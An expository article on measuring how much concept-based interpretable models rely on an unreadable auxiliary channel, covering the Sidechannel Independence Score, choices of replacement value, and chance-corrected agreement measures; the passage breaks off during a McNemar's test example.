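# Measuring and penalising a model's reliance on an auxiliary channel

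## Why some interpretable models have a second, unreadable channel

A neural network usually turns an input into an answer through thousands or millions of intermediate numbers that mean nothing to a person. Some interpretable models instead route the computation through a small set of quantities that people have names for. Many of these models also have an auxiliary channel (also called a sidechannel, residual or sidepath), which carries information from the input to the answer without passing through the named quantities. Such a model can look readable and still get most of its answers through the auxiliary channel.

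A model's reliance on a channel is how much its predictions change when the channel's information is removed. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, proposed a score for reliance and a training penalty that reduces it. Both are easier to understand after seeing why people add an unreadable channel to a model meant to be readable.

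### From photograph to concepts to species

The readable part is usually a concept bottleneck model, a design that *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) adapted from older work to modern neural networks. In one of the paper's two tasks, the model identifies the species of a bird in a photograph from 200 possibilities. The first half of the model, the concept predictor, estimates from the pixels whether each of 112 concepts is present. These concepts are human-named properties such as wing colour or beak shape. The second half, the label predictor, computes the species from those 112 estimates alone. Training therefore needs photographs labelled with both the properties and the species.

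Since the label predictor has no other input, a reader can trace "crow" back to black wings and a black beak. A user can also correct the model through a concept intervention, which means replacing a predicted concept with its true value at test time and having the model recompute the label. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak. Changing its size from "medium" to "large", with every other concept left the same, may move the prediction from crow to raven. In Koh and colleagues' other task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

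The bottleneck reduced accuracy fairly little in these experiments. On the birds, an ordinary network got the species wrong 17.5% of the time, against 19.9% for the best bottleneck model, whose two halves Koh and colleagues trained together. When they trained the concept predictor separately, the error rate was about 24%. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network.

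### What missing concepts cost

A concept-based model depends on having the right concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this requirement as $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$, which means that once the concepts $C$ are known, the input $X$ holds almost no further information about the label $Y$. A concept set that fails this test is incomplete. For example, a list of animal properties without "scales" makes reptiles hard to identify. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incompleteness is normal outside benchmarks, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every property a future task will need.

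Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared models on complete and incomplete versions of two datasets. The incomplete version of CUB, a bird dataset, keeps 22 of the 112 concepts, all about the bill, head, breast, wing shape or tail. AwA2 has photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts, and its incomplete version keeps nine: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. One of the models was a hard concept bottleneck, which turns each concept prediction into a yes or no before the label predictor receives it.

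| Accuracy (%) in Marcou and colleagues | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concept bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Black-box network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

With the full concept sets there is no gap to speak of. With the reduced sets the bottleneck falls 17 points behind the black box on birds and 24 points behind on animals. (The black box never uses the concepts, so its own small drop on birds needs another explanation. Probably it is that Marcou and colleagues gave its hidden layer 20 units more than the number of concepts, so that the layer shrank along with the concept set.)

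In the last row, a linear classifier given the true values of the nine animal concepts reaches only 76.2%, so the missing concepts do limit the bottleneck's accuracy. On the birds, the true values of the 22 remaining concepts are enough for 84.9%, far more than the black box achieves from the pixels. The bottleneck's 47.9% must therefore be due in large part to mistakes in predicting the concepts, as well as to the missing concepts. With 112 concepts, the correct predictions can presumably make up for a few wrong ones, but this is harder with 22. The 84.9% is also inflated, because every photograph of a species carries the same concept labels, whether or not the property is visible in that photograph, so the true concepts work partly as a code for the species.

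### Adding the channel

In 2020, Koh and colleagues suggested adding a direct side channel from input to label for cases where the concept set is incomplete. The channel gives the label predictor information besides the concepts. They also pointed out that if a user corrects the wing colour from black to red, the channel may still carry information about black wings, which can influence the predicted label despite the correction. They tentatively suggested regularising the channel, which means adding a term to the training objective that restrains it.

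An unreadable channel can raise accuracy substantially. On a 22-concept version of the bird task, Espinosa Zarlenga added 500 units with no assigned meaning alongside the concepts and reached 73.3%, against 47.6% for a plain bottleneck. The model with these units also had an extra training term to keep it responsive to interventions. Language models with concept layers show a similar effect. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), removing the unreadable residual lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, from about 0.36 to 0.31. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that the extra neurons undermine the interpretability that motivated the bottleneck. They instead try to narrow the accuracy gap by training the bottleneck to imitate an opaque model.

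Leakage is another reason for a channel, besides missing information. It occurs when a concept's predicted value carries information beyond the concept's stated meaning. For example, a model might output 0.83 for "black wings" on one photograph and 0.79 on another, and the label predictor might use the difference to infer something about the species that wing colour does not reveal. Formally, concept $i$ leaks information about the task when $I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, meaning that the predicted concept $\hat C_i$ is more informative about the label than the true concept $C_i$. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy from two concepts that should have allowed only 50%. According to *Clarity* (2026), some methods add a side channel to reduce the pressure on the concept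 predictor to carry this extra information, but doing so makes the model a partial black box. Espinosa Zarlenga uses "leakage" more broadly, to include information that travels through a side channel.

A channel can also help when the concepts already contain everything the task needs, if the label predictor has been kept so simple for readability that it cannot make full use of them. Debot and Marra illustrate this with a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. No linear layer can compute that label from the two concepts alone. But the channel can carry two further signals, "the first and not the second" and "the second and not the first", which a linear layer can add to get the label.

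### One formula, six designs

Debot and Marra observe that models with a channel differ in many details but share one structure, which they write as

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,\,z} p(c \mid x)\; p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid c, z).$$

Here $x$ is the input (the photograph), $y$ is the label (the species), $c$ is one possible setting of all the concepts, and $z$ is one possible value of the channel. The concept predictor, $p(c \mid x)$, gives the probability of each setting of the concepts for this photograph. The term $p(z \mid x)$ does the same for the channel, and $p(y \mid c, z)$ is the label predictor. The sum runs over every combination of $c$ and $z$ and weights each by its probability. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum.

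To take a made-up case, let the only concept be "black wings", with probability 0.9, and let the channel be a single switch that is on with probability 0.8. Suppose the label predictor gives "crow" a probability of 0.9 when the wings are black and the switch is on, 0.3 for black wings alone, 0.6 for the switch alone and 0.1 for neither. The probability of "crow" is then

$$0.9 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 0.9 + 0.9 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 0.3 + 0.1 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 0.6 + 0.1 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 0.1 = 0.752.$$

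Many models compute a single value $\hat c$ for the concepts and a single value $\hat z$ for the channel, so the sum has only one term, $p(y \mid \hat c, \hat z)$. In the formula, the photograph can influence the label only through $c$ or $z$.

In a concept residual model (CRM), the channel is an embedding, a vector of numbers with no assigned meaning that a network computes from the input. The label predictor is a neural network that takes both the concepts and the embedding as input. Debot and Marra trace the design to Mahinpei and colleagues, who tried a small version in which one extra unit was meant to stand in for one missing concept. The linear residual model (LRM), which Debot and Marra defined for their own experiments, has the same channel, but its label predictor is a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

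The concept embedding model (CEM) of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues has its second channel in the vectors that represent the concepts, not in a separate component. For each concept, the model computes two vectors from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the concept's predicted probability. The label predictor receives the mixed vectors, which can differ between two photographs with identical concept predictions.

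In two further designs, the channel is a logical rule. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) presents the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), in which neural networks build a new rule for each input. They give every concept two numbers, one for whether it is relevant and one for whether it should be true or false. A rule for "banana" might require the object to be yellow and not round, and ignore whether it is soft. The model then applies the rule to the predicted concepts to get the label.

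The Concept Memory Reasoner (CMR), introduced in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024), learns a fixed rulebook that people can inspect before anyone uses the model. For each input, a neural network picks one rule, and the channel is that choice, written as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the selected rule.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) build a hybrid post-hoc model (PCBM-h) from a trained network. They first fit a readable predictor on concepts extracted from the network's internal representation. They then freeze this predictor and fit a second one directly on the representation. The second predictor's output, which is added to the first's, is the unreadable channel. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 0.520 with the concepts alone, 0.680 with both outputs,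 and 0.701 for the original network.

### Two meanings of "interpretable"

Several of these designs end in a step that anyone can follow, such as a weighted sum or a short rule, but this does not by itself make the whole prediction readable. Debot and Marra distinguish two properties. A model is functionally interpretable if people can read the mapping from the concepts and the channel to the label. What counts as readable depends on the user, but linear layers, logic rules and small decision trees are the standard cases. A prediction is representation-interpretable if it derives only from units of information that people can read, which in these models means only from the concepts.

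In one example, a model has a linear last layer and a channel made of a single neuron, and training has put the label itself into that neuron. The linear layer can give every concept a weight of zero and copy the label from the channel. The model is functionally interpretable, since the weights show that the answer came from the channel, but the channel's value was produced by an opaque network. If the neuron instead always holds the same dummy value and the last step is a neural network, the model is representation-interpretable because its prediction depends only on the concepts, although nobody can follow how the last step combines them.

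A plain concept bottleneck is representation-interpretable with any label predictor, provided that its concepts do not leak. A model with an auxiliary channel is less representation-interpretable the more it relies on that channel. Debot and Marra classify LRM, DCR, CMR and PCBM-h as functionally interpretable, but not CRM or CEM. Their classification of CEM applies to their own version, which ends in a neural network; the 2022 original used a linear layer.

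The rule-based models allow much the same thing as the one-neuron case. Debot and colleagues proved that CMR can reproduce any yes-or-no classifier with only three rules, whatever the concepts are. The first rule is always true, the second requires every concept to be true, and the third requires every concept to be false. The selecting network outputs "yes" by picking the first rule and "no" by picking whichever of the other two fails on the current concepts. Each rule is readable, but the label comes entirely from the selection. Debot and colleagues acknowledge this and steer training towards rules that resemble the concept patterns the model applies them to.

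Researchers dispute whether a rule should count as unreadable. Barbiero and colleagues describe DCR's decisions as totally interpretable because the rule runs on concepts with clear meanings. Debot and Marra disagree, even though Marra is an author of both papers. Suppose that all five concepts are true and the network produces a rule requiring all five. A reader can check that the rule gives the right label, but can't know why the network produced it instead of a rule requiring only the first two concepts, or one that is always true. In the last case, the concepts play no part in the answer. This standard is strict, since a rule that can be checked against the concepts is surely more informative than a vector of 128 numbers. The definition still treats both as part of the channel, because training didn't tie the network's output to an agreed meaning in either case.

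## Removing the channel: what to put in its place

To measure reliance on the channel, a researcher computes each prediction twice, once as usual and once without the channel's information. The label predictor can't run without both the concepts and the channel as input, so the researcher has to put something in the channel's place, and the choice of replacement can determine how much reliance they measure.

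Debot and Marra write the removal as one change to their formula. In the full prediction, $p(z \mid x)$ gives the channel's value for this particular input. In the channel-removed prediction, a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every input takes its place:

$$p(\bar y \mid x) = \sum_{c,\,z} p(c \mid x)\; p(z)\; p(y \mid c, z).$$

The input can now affect the label only through the concepts. Any distribution that ignores the input fits this definition, including one that always gives the same value, so the formula does not specify which distribution to use.

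The same problem comes up in explaining ordinary models. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that remove parts of a model's input, and lists 14 ways they do so. It defines a part as fully removed only if changing it no longer affects the output. Blurring a region of a photograph doesn't fully remove it, because large shapes such as mountains remain visible. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) sets a stricter standard for components inside a network, requiring the replacement to be statistically independent of the whole input.

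For an auxiliary channel, the main options are these:

| What goes in the channel's place | What the comparison measures | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The effect of one arbitrary value | None |
| The average channel value | The effect of one central value | One pass over the training data |
| Every other input's value, with the predictions averaged | The effect of not knowing this input's channel value | Many runs of the label predictor per input |
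| One other input's value (shuffling) | The effect of a wrong channel value | One run per input, more to reduce noise |
| A learned constant | The smallest effect that any single value can have | A fitting run |
| A value generated from the concepts | What the channel adds to the concepts | A model of the channel given the concepts |
| Nothing, after retraining without a channel | What a channel is worth to the training procedure | A second training run |

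### Zero and the average value

Zero is the simplest replacement, but it often has no special meaning in the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares replacing the outputs of language model components with zero and with their average values. Each component adds its output to a running total that later layers read. The average keeps the part of the output that is the same for every input, while zero removes that part too, so later layers may receive totals unlike any from training. In the experiments, zero was more disruptive, and more components had to be kept to preserve performance.

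The average value can also be far from anything the channel ever produces. Take an invented channel that is −1 or +1 equally often. Whatever the concepts are, the label predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 at either value, but 0.1 at zero. Training never included a zero, so nothing in training corrected the output there. Averaging the predictions over the two real values gives

$$0.5 \cdot 0.9 + 0.5 \cdot 0.9 = 0.9,$$

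which is the same as the full prediction on every input, so there is no reliance. The average channel value, however, is zero. Inserting it gives 0.1 and flips every label from "yes" to "no", which looks like total reliance.

Averaging the predictions gives the right result in this case, because the channel could switch between its two values without changing any answer. The other result only describes the predictor at a point that no input reaches.

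This matters for Debot and Marra's own measurements. Their definition averages over the channel values of the training set, but for models whose channel is an embedding, they inserted the average embedding instead. They did this only for models trained without the reliance penalty and used a learned prior for those trained with it, which complicates comparisons between the two groups. They thought the exact calculation would take too much computation, since two images almost never produce the same embedding and the label predictor would have to run once per training image for every test image. A random sample would have taken much less. With 400 sampled embeddings, the standard error of the average is at most 0.025, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and only the label predictor has to run again. A real network probably behaves less erratically between its training values than the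 invented one, but we can't tell from the average embedding alone.

Even a linear label predictor can give different labels under the two calculations. Suppose its score for "yes", before conversion to a probability, is −1 for three channel values and +10 for a fourth. The average channel value gives a score of 1.75, so the label is "yes". The four probabilities are about 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 and 1.00, which average 0.45, so the label is "no".

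A fixed replacement may also favour a particular label. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) studied the pixel replacements used to test methods that rank an image's pixels by importance. When they replaced an entire image, the network still confidently predicted a class with most of the replacements they tried. Replacements that removed more information also produced images less like the training data. The choice of replacement changed which ranking method scored best, and they proved that this happens even for linear models. As a remedy, they constructed an image that brings the activations of the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This image depends on the network but not on the image under test, much like a learned constant for a channel.

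### Values from other inputs

Averaging predictions and shuffling both use channel values that real inputs produced, so neither can insert a value like the zero in the example. They can still give different results. Suppose the channel is +1 on 70% of inputs and −1 on the rest, and the predictor ignores the concepts and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 at +1 and 0.1 at −1. The averaged prediction is $0.7 \cdot 0.9 + 0.3 \cdot 0.1 = 0.66$, so it is "yes" for every input and matches the full prediction on 70% of them. With shuffling, the labels match only when the borrowed value equals the original, which happens on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of inputs. The match rate is lower because shuffling gives the predictor the wrong channel value on some inputs, whereas averaging uses its average prediction over all channel values.

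Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, built a general measure of reliance on shuffling. They define model reliance as the model's expected loss after the swap, divided by its ordinary expected loss. With the channel as the variable of interest, this is

$$MR(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f,\,(y^{(b)}, c^{(b)}, z^{(a)})\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f,\,(y, c, z)\big)},$$

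where $L$ is the loss, $a$ and $b$ are two independently drawn inputs, and the model receives the concepts of $b$ with the channel value of $a$. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the channel doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance. It can fall below 1 if the model uses the variable in the wrong direction, for example by treating it as a sign of "yes" when it is a sign of "no".

Fisher and colleagues estimate the numerator by pairing each input's value with every other input, which takes 999,000 runs for 1,000 inputs. They can also split the data into halves and exchange values between them, which takes 1,000 runs. The ratio can miss swaps that change many predictions but leave the number of errors the same, because it compares losses measured against the true labels.

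Shuffling uses real channel values, but it can pair them with concepts they wouldn't naturally occur with. A photograph of a crow gives concepts such as black wings, and its channel value might reflect the bird's shape. Shuffling can replace that value with one from a photograph of a flamingo. The predictor was never trained on this pair, so its output may be as arbitrary as the output at zero in the earlier example. Averaging predictions has the same weakness, since it runs the predictor on the same unnatural pairs.

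Hooker and Mentch (2019) made this objection to shuffling in general in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. In their example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, and shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. They also simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two strongly correlated features. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, learned this correctly where there was data. There was no data where one feature was high and the other low, so the trees used values from the nearest data, and the forest's predictions there partly followed the irrelevant feature. Shuffling moved many test points into those regions and made the irrelevant feature look important.

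The forest's output did change with the irrelevant feature at those points, so shuffling correctly measured how the function behaves there, but that behaviour doesn't affect predictions on real inputs. The objection applies strongly to an auxiliary channel, because the concepts and the channel come from the same photograph and will usually be correlated.

Rudin, one of the three researchers who proposed model reliance, later joined Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) in calling unrestricted shuffling flawed. Their paper, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, proposes alternatives that keep the shuffled data close to the original. In one, they predict the variable from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. They first convert each variable to a normal distribution so that the new values stay within the observed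 range.

One test of this used a linear regression with interaction terms to predict Boston house prices. Unrestricted shuffling of a zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was 84.3, so the shuffled model did much worse than one that always predicts the average price. With the restricted shuffle, the increase was 0.72. A second restricted method, which generates artificial copies of the variable, still gave 54, so the result also depends on which restricted method is used. Extrapolation mattered much less for a random forest trained on the same data, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

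### A value generated from the concepts

Restricted shuffling leads to a replacement drawn from $q(z \mid c)$, the distribution of channel values that usually accompany the input's concepts. A crow's concepts would then be paired with the channel value of some other black bird. If the concepts are binary and few, a researcher can shuffle channel values among inputs with identical concept predictions. With 112 concepts, most photographs will have few or no exact matches, so the researcher has to train a model to generate the channel value. A poor generator can bring back the unnatural pairs.

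For a linear predictor, the difference from ordinary shuffling has an exact form. If the output contains the term $\beta z$ for a single-number channel, shuffling changes the output by an average squared amount of

$$2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z),$$

whereas drawing the value from $q(z \mid c)$ changes it by

$$2\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(z \mid c)\big].$$

The second expression includes only the variation that remains once the concepts are known. In a simulation by Borgonovo and colleagues, based on one by Hooker and Mentch, two features each had a coefficient of 1. When the features were independent, the second expression was 0.167 for each, the same as under ordinary shuffling. At a correlation of 0.9, it was 0.033, although the coefficients had not changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state the general rule that removal by independent values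 and removal by conditional values give the same result only when the features are independent.

Suppose the channel exactly copies information in the concepts. Then $\mathrm{Var}(z \mid c)$ is zero, and every draw from $q(z \mid c)$ equals the original channel value. The comparison shows no reliance, even if the predictor ignores the concepts and copies the label from the channel.

For this reason, Debot and Marra reject $q(z \mid c)$, which an earlier measure, the completeness score, uses. They add that the generator would itself be a neural network between the concepts and the label, so even a model with a readable last step would become unreadable once the channel was removed. But Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional replacement is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

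The disagreement comes from different aims. Covert and colleagues want to know what information a feature contributes, and a channel that repeats the concepts contributes none. Debot and Marra want to know whether the model reached its prediction by a route that people can read. Drawing the replacement from $q(z \mid c)$ would hide the model's reliance on a channel that repeats the concepts. For their purpose, the replacement must therefore also be independent of the concepts, even though this creates some unnatural pairs of concepts and channel values.

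### A learned constant

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information about the input, and only this damage reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that disturbs the model least. If $\mathcal{M}(x, a)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, they choose

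$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\; L\big(\mathcal{M}(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the model's own ordinary output, not the true label. No replacement drawn independently of the input can have a lower expected loss. A random replacement's expected loss is an average over the constants it might draw, and the best constant is at least as good as that average. (The guarantee does not cover averaging the predictions before comparing them, which can come closer to the full predictions than any constant does.)

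One experiment compared four replacement values in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by replacing the output of one internal component at a time. The test sentences described Mary and John going to a store and Mary giving an apple to someone, and the correct continuation was "John". For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 33.0% of the loss with the average value and 17.7% of the loss with a value from another input. All four replacements delete the same information, so for a typical component at least two thirds of the damage from the usual methods came from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads the rest of the model.

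*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside language models, describes a procedure that starts from the average value and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out data stops improving. This can fail on the −1/+1 channel when the average is zero. If the predictor's output is a smooth function of the channel value and symmetric around zero, its slope at zero is zero, so gradient descent never moves. Starting from several random values, or from some real channel values, would avoid this.

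The recipe also fits the constant to the correct text, whereas Li and Janson fit it to the model's own output. Their target is better for measuring reliance, because a constant fitted to the correct text may correct some of the full model's mistakes, and each correction would count as a changed prediction.

A learned constant can make reliance look smaller than it is when one label is much more common than the others. The constant may push the predictor towards the common label, and the predictions made with the channel and with the constant will then agree on most inputs even if the concepts contribute nothing.

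For the models with an embedding, Debot and Marra's learned prior is also a constant, a single trainable vector of the same size as the embedding. They fit it together with the rest of the model, so the label predictor and the constant can adapt to each other. Training this way is simpler and takes less compute than averaging over the data, but a researcher given a finished model can only use Li and Janson's version, which leaves the model unchanged.

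### Training with the channel missing

Zero can become a sensible replacement if training includes it. Debot and Marra set the whole channel to zero for randomly chosen training batches, an approach inspired by *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). On those batches, the predictor receives information only from the concepts, so cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is lowest when the predictor outputs $p(y \mid c)$, the actual frequency of each label among inputs with those concepts. Covert and colleagues point out that a model trained this way learns to treat zero as "missing" rather than as an ordinary value.

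In the −1/+1 example, suppose "yes" is the true label for 90% of inputs, whatever their concepts. Training with random zeros would raise the output at zero from 0.1 towards 0.9, and inserting zero would then give the same answer as averaging the predictions.

This requires control over training, and it produces a different model than ordinary training would. It can also mislead, because a large enough label predictor can learn two separate computations, one for when the channel is zero and another for when it isn't. The channel-removed prediction then shows how well the concepts could do by themselves, but it reveals little about how the full prediction uses them.

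Retraining without the channel goes further by comparing two separate models, one trained with the channel and one without it. Espinosa Zarlenga compared bird models with and without extra units in this way. Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining because it never tests a model on unnatural combinations of inputs. They also describe a variant that shuffles the feature before retraining, so the new model has as many inputs as the old one.

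Fisher and colleagues object that comparing two models can't show how much either relies on the variable. They call the result algorithm reliance, since the models share only the training algorithm. For example, when the concepts contain everything the task needs, a model may still take all its answers from the channel. A second model without a channel could match its accuracy, so the comparison would suggest that the channel hardly matters. The comparison is useful for deciding whether to build a channel, but not for checking a model that already has one.

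### Why the rule-based model needs its own replacement

In the Concept Memory Reasoner (CMR), the channel picks one rule from a learned rulebook for each input. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of three concepts is true, and the rulebook has one rule for each concept, which holds when only that concept is true. For an input where only the second concept is true, the full model picks the rule for that concept and answers "yes".

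If the model picks the three rules equally often over the training set, averaging gives each a weight of one third. Only the second rule holds for this input, so the averaged probability of "yes" is one third and the label becomes "no". All the other "yes" labels also become "no", even though the readable rulebook contains everything the task needs.

Debot and Marra explain that averaging still applies one rule at a time and only adds uncertainty about which one. They say this leaves the model without the channel no more expressive than a linear classifier. That seems too strong, because the average here is one third when exactly one concept is true and zero otherwise, and no linear classifier can separate those cases. But the usual threshold of 0.5 puts both values in the same class.

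Their replacement for CMR applies every rule to the concepts and answers "yes" if at least one rule holds. In the example, this reproduces the full prediction on every input. The channel never selects all the rules at once in ordinary use, so this is another value from outside the training distribution. This matters less than it would for a neural label predictor, because each rule has a definite result for any setting of the concepts.

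However, the OR not only removes the channel but also changes how the model combines its rules. The comparison therefore measures how often the whole rulebook, read as a list of sufficient conditions, gives the same answer as the selected rule. If the rulebook includes a rule that is always true, as in the three-rule construction that can reproduce any yes-or-no classifier, the OR answers "yes" to every input. The two predictions then differ wherever the full model answers "no" and agree wherever it answers "yes", even though the selecting network decided the answer in both cases.

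## Comparing the two predictions and computing a score

Once a replacement is in place, a researcher can compare the full and channel-removed predictions. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two predictions give the same label:

$$\mathrm{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(X)}\big[\mathbb{1}[y_x = \bar y_x]\big].$$

Here $y_x$ is the label from the full prediction and $\bar y_x$ is the label from the channel-removed prediction. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the labels match and 0 when they differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over all the inputs the model might receive. Debot and Marra describe SIS in words as how often the prediction changes when the channel is removed, but their formula gives how often it stays the same. Reliance is 1 − SIS, the fraction of predictions that change.

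Nobody can average over every possible input, so in practice the score is an estimate from a dataset:

1. Take inputs that played no part in training the model or fitting the replacement. A network can memorise training labels through its channel, so agreement on the training data may not carry over to new inputs.
2. Run the model on each input as usual and keep the probabilities. Then run the label predictor again on the same concept predictions, with the replacement in the channel's place.
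3. Turn both sets of probabilities into labels by the rule that the model's users apply, such as "yes" above 0.5.
4. Count the inputs on which the labels match and divide by the number of inputs.

Computing SIS doesn't require the true labels, because it depends only on whether predictions change, not whether they are right. A researcher can therefore compute it on unlabelled inputs to a model already in use.

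### When a model has several outputs

One of Debot and Marra's two datasets is MNIST-Addition, where each input is a pair of handwritten digits and the task is to give their sum. The models have a separate yes-or-no output for each of the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. If one prediction is 7 and the other is 12, they match on 17 of the 19 outputs, so averaging over outputs would give 89% agreement for two different answers. Debot and Marra instead use a "subset" version of SIS, in which an input counts as a match only if all its outputs match.

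With a threshold on each output, a model can also give no sum. Suppose the full prediction gives 7 a probability of 0.95, while the channel-removed prediction gives it 0.40 and every other sum less. At a threshold of 0.5, the second prediction contains no sum, so the input counts as a mismatch. If the researcher compared the most probable sums instead, it would count as a match.

The other dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the models predict three labels for each: male, young and attractive. For CelebA, Debot and Marra use the ordinary SIS, presumably averaged over the three labels. If each label matches on 90% of the photographs, all three can match on anywhere from 70% to 90% of them. A score on CelebA is therefore not directly comparable with one on MNIST-Addition.

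### Agreement on a common label

Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, the full model predicts "yes" for 300, the channel-removed model predicts "yes" for 200, and both do so for 150 (all invented numbers). The remaining counts follow:

| | Channel removed: yes | Channel removed: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: yes | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Full: no | 50 | 650 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

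The labels match on 150 + 650 = 800 inputs, so SIS is 80%. But a channel-removed model that also ignored the concepts and always predicted "no" would still match the full model on 700 inputs and score 70%. That score is literally correct as a measure of independence from the channel, but those 700 predictions don't come from the concepts either.

Splitting the score by the full model's label reveals the problem. Removing the channel leaves 93% of the "no" predictions unchanged (650 of 700), but only 50% of the "yes" predictions (150 of 300). For the model that always predicts "no", the two figures are 100% and 0%.

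Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, puts the correction into one number. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two unrelated sets of labels that have the same frequencies. In the example, the expected agreement is $0.3 \cdot 0.2 + 0.7 \cdot 0.8 = 0.62$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.47.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model that always predicts "no" gets 0, since its observed and expected agreement are both 70%. The correction hardly matters with many classes of similar size, because chance agreement is low. For 200 equally common bird species, it is 0.5%.

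Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa by imagining that one classifier copies the other's label with some probability and otherwise picks a label at random. If both classifiers use each label equally often, kappa equals the copying probability. If not, kappa equals the copying probability times a correction factor. That factor is about 1.11 here, so the copying probability is about 0.43.

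With two labels, there is a simpler way to compute the same number. The channel-removed model predicts "yes" on 50% of the inputs where the full model predicts "yes", and on 7% (50 of 700) of those where the full model predicts "no". Random picks would produce "yes" equally often in both groups, so the difference of 43 points must come from copying. Copying is only an interpretation of the number, since both predictions come from the same network. The difference is probably easier to explain to a user than kappa.

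Kappa is undefined if both models always give the same single label, because the formula then divides zero by zero. It also can't reach 1 when the two models' label frequencies differ. If one model gives 300 "yes" labels and the other gives 200, they must disagree on at least 100 inputs, so kappa can't exceed 0.74 in the example, however well the concepts work.

Klein and colleagues discuss these problems for error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced. Error consistency uses kappa to compare which inputs two classifiers get right. For reliance, it is better to apply kappa to the predicted labels, because error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. If a bird model answered "raven" with its channel and "gull" without it, and both were wrong, error consistency would not register the change.

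The same problem with common labels arises in research on chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same multiple-choice answer with and without this reasoning, which has the same form as SIS. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the measurement on other models, then divided the result by how often a model picks the same letter after the answer choices are reordered. Small models had often given the same answer with and without reasoning, largely because they favoured a particular letter, and their scores fell after the correction.

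The corrected score had a different weakness, which was that it correlated strongly with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.74$), while the raw score hardly did ($R^2 = 0.025$). The divisor is probably part of the reason. An accurate model still picks the correct answer after it moves to a new position, so it seldom repeats the same letter, which makes the divisor small and the score high. Because a correction for chance can introduce a dependence like this, it is safer to publish the raw score as well.

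McNemar's test is another common tool for paired labels. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) uses it along with kappa to compare two automatic judges of chains of thought. On one group of 650 cases the judges agreed 50.9% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.11. The test looks at the two kinds of mismatch, which in the invented table number 150 and 50:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(150 - 50)^2}{150 + 50} = 50.$$

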